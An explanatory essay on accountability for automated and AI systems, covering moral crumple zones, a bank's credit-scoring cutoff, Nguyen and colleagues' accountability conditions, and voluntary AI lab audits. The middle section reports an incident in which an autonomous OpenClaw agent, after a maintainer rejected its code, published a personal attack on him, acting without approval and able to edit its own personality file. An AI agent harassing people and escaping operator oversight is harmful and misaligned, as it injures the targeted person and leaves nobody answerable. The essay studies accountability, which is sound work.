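Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had suddenly had to take over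 an aircraft that automation normally kept under control.

The loan officer is in a similar position. The decorator met him, and his name is on the letter. A detailed log could make things worse for him. It would record that he clicked "refuse" at 10:42, while the decision to set the cutoff at 600 might appear only in the minutes of a meeting two years earlier. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for people who are formally responsible but lack the authority to intervene. Article 26 of the AI Act, which does not yet apply, is meant to prevent this by requiring deployers to give human overseers the necessary authority.

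Explanations can also shift blame. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that an explanation can make people seem to control a system when they don't. Blame may then move from the designers to the people who use the system or are subject to its decisions. Lima and colleagues also worry that people may blame the system itself if it gives reasons. They recommend binding rules to stop designers from escaping responsibility.

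Suppose the bank tells the decorator that an income of €72,000 would have got her the loan. If she applies again with €55,000 and is refused, people may feel she had fair warning, although she had no say in the formula and perhaps no way to earn more. Similarly, if the officer receives an explanation with each score, the bank can say that he knew the reasons and agreed with them.

This need not contradict Baum and colleagues, who wanted explanations to make the hiring manager Herbert responsible for his decisions. Herbert has the final say, whereas the loan officer cannot overrule the score, so an explanation increases the officer's share of the blame without giving him more control. A regulator that wants to know whether explanations are working should therefore ask what recipients can do with them.

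### The agent whose operator stayed hidden

An incident in February 2026 came close to being fully visible with nobody accountable for it. OpenClaw is open-source software for running AI agents with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. A personal attack on him of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog.

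Anyone could read OpenClaw's code, the attack and the agent's public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, used that activity to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, but nobody knew who had set the agent up.

The operator came forward after six days, but anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment". In Shambaugh's follow-up post, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and recalls usually answering the agent's questions with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also released the file describing the agent's personality, which contained the instruction "Don't stand down". Either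 the operator or the agent may have written that line, because the agent could edit the file.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human only pretended to be an AI. Much was on the public record, but the evidence needed to resolve this uncertainty was private, including the operator's messages to the agent and the earlier versions of the personality file. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything the agent did.

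Shambaugh knew a good deal about the agent but had nobody to hold to account for what it did. He contrasts it with Ars Technica, a news website that covered the story and attributed invented, AI-generated quotations to him. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The site was not especially transparent, since Shambaugh had to ask it to restore the original article and explain exactly why it had withdrawn the piece. But more than 1,300 people commented on its statement, and they knew whom to criticise. Readers could hold the newsroom to account without knowing how the software had produced the quotations.

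### Seventeen conditions out of twenty

Nguyen and colleagues use this incident to test a broader theory. They reviewed 15 papers on unaccountable AI and reanalysed 27 interviews they had conducted with technical, legal and other AI professionals for a related project. These sources yielded 20 conditions that prevent accountability, and the team wrote a diagnostic question for each. They answered the questions for OpenClaw using its documentation, Shambaugh's account of the incident and an independent security analysis, and found 17 of the 20 conditions.

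They found no evidence that people deferred to the system's judgement, that anyone claimed it was too complex to govern, or that profit took priority over accountability. They note that these conditions might still exist without appearing in the three sources.

Nguyen and colleagues chose an extreme case, as they acknowledge, and suggest trying the questions on systems under stricter rules, such as credit scoring. The loan case gives a rough idea of what such a trial might find:

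| Question | OpenClaw agent, according to Nguyen and colleagues | The bank's credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Is it clear which organisation is accountable? | No, the supply chain has five layers and the software's licence disclaims all liability | Partly, since the bank must answer for its decision but may blame the vendor for the score |
| Can people trace a bad outcome to its source? | No, nobody had registered the agent or could reconstruct the causes | Yes for the missed payment, if the bank keeps its logs |
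| Can human oversight keep up? | No, the attack appeared too quickly for anyone to intervene | Yes, because an officer handles each application |
| Does the person formally responsible have authority to intervene? | No, there is no central off switch | No, if the officer cannot overrule the cutoff |
| Can the AI system understand or learn from consequences? | No, the agent posted an apology and then went on submitting code elsewhere | No |

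Given Nguyen and colleagues' view of what AI can experience, the answer in the last row would be the same for any current AI system. So would the answers to whether the system is a legal or natural person. At least three of the 17 conditions therefore don't distinguish OpenClaw from other current AI systems, and the total makes it look more unusual than it is.

Some of the other answers describe choices as if they were facts about the technology. The agent was too fast for human oversight partly because its operator had told it not to ask before responding. Requiring approval before it published anything would have slowed it down. Nguyen and colleagues also attribute the agent's human-like identity to OpenClaw's default settings rather than to deliberate disguise. The default personality file does describe an agent as "becoming someone". But the operator gave this agent its own accounts and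 told it to write a blog, and the final version of its personality file called it a programming "God", which the default did not.

Practitioners often didn't know about the accountability standards for their own work. This problem came up in 20 passages from the interviews and in none from the 15 papers. Publishing a stricter standard will not help the decorator if the vendor's engineers have never heard of the existing one.

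### Impossible, or only impossible as things stand?

According to Nguyen and colleagues, some arrangements make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". They compare being accountable to being a company director. Becoming a director takes more than expertise, because the position exists only under rules that create it and say who can hold it. Accountability likewise needs someone who can explain their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. If an arrangement contains no such person, they argue, more audits or documents will not make anyone accountable.

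A legislature could change this arrangement by requiring every agent to have a registered operator, just as company law created the position of director. Shambaugh calls for rules of this kind, covering agent identification, operator liability and platforms' duty to enforce both. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe already links agents to verified people or organisations.

Nguyen and colleagues largely accept this. They say that no effort can succeed while an arrangement *persists*, and they place arrangements on a scale according to how deeply people would have to change them. At one end, an organisation can solve the problem with existing measures, such as deciding who is responsible for what. In the middle, solving it takes new laws or incentives, such as fines larger than the profit from breaking the rules. Only at the far end is accountability conceptually impossible,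 because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse.

This makes the claim of impossibility much less dramatic, because if any effort that succeeds counts as changing the arrangement, then almost by definition no effort can succeed within it. And at the far end of the scale, the impossibility concerns only the AI system. One interviewee observed that someone bitten by a dog sues the owner. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same conclusion when they suggest making humans liable regardless of fault, or restricting the use of such systems.

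Timing makes the claim stronger than this reply allows. If nobody registered an agent or kept its messages, a law passed the following year cannot recover that information. It may never be possible to hold anyone accountable for that harm, even though ensuring accountability beforehand would have been easy. Shambaugh's case may not have been that hopeless, since he found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them for fear of a witch hunt.

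Changing the arrangement can also be difficult in practice. People can run open-source models on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor their use. Some organisations also benefit when nobody has to answer for a decision. Nguyen and colleagues borrow the term "accountability sink" for a bureaucracy or algorithm structured so that nobody can identify who is to blame. A bank that benefited from saying "the computer decided" would have little reason to give its officers more authority. Changing such an arrangement may therefore take a law, but calling accountability impossible would give the bank an excuse to resist one.

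### What audits and sanctions add

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) uses three phases of accountability that closely follow Bovens's definition: information, debate, and judgement with any sanction. In ancient Athens, officials had to justify themselves to the assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Those who failed could face a trial that ended in exile or death.

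Publishing the figure of 188 completes only the first phase. An outside audit can help with the second, because an auditor with access to both companies' records could ask why the bank uses a single cutoff and check whether the answer is true. The decorator has neither the access nor the training to do this. But if the auditor can only write a report, someone else must carry out the third phase.

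That phase can involve more than punishment. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from work on public services. In the loan case, *redress* would mean reconsidering the people the bank wrongly refused, and *compensation* might cover the work the decorator lost because she had no van. A *sanction* could be a fine. A *guarantee of non-repetition* might be a new cutoff, better training for loan officers and regular checks. The decorator would probably care most about redress, which a fine paid to the state would not give her.

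Sanctions also have drawbacks. Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people who expect to be held to account take fewer risks. A bank that feared a fine for misjudging self-employed applicants might stop lending to them altogether. Nguyen and colleagues warn that relying heavily on sanctions can discourage companies from dealing with problems early, and they recommend rewards as well. A regulator could reduce the fine for a bank that found and corrected an unfair cutoff itself. Aviation authorities make a similar compromise with pilots who report their own mistakes.

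The largest American AI developers recently promised outside audits. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

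The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses weaker wording for each company's board, which "will aim to" have an independent committee review compliance by the same date.

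These promises go beyond disclosure, because an auditor and an independent committee can ask questions, but they do little for the phase of judgement and sanction. The accord is voluntary, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it carries no penalty for missing a date. A company that missed one would face bad publicity, which matters only if its customers, investors or the government care. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

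The companies will hire their own auditors, so the auditors will have the same reason to go easy on them as the outside evaluators whom developers invite to test their models. An independent body could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditors, even if the companies still paid them. None of the five dated commitments requires the companies to publish what the auditors find, so by February the public may know that all six companies have auditors but not whether any auditor has found a problem.
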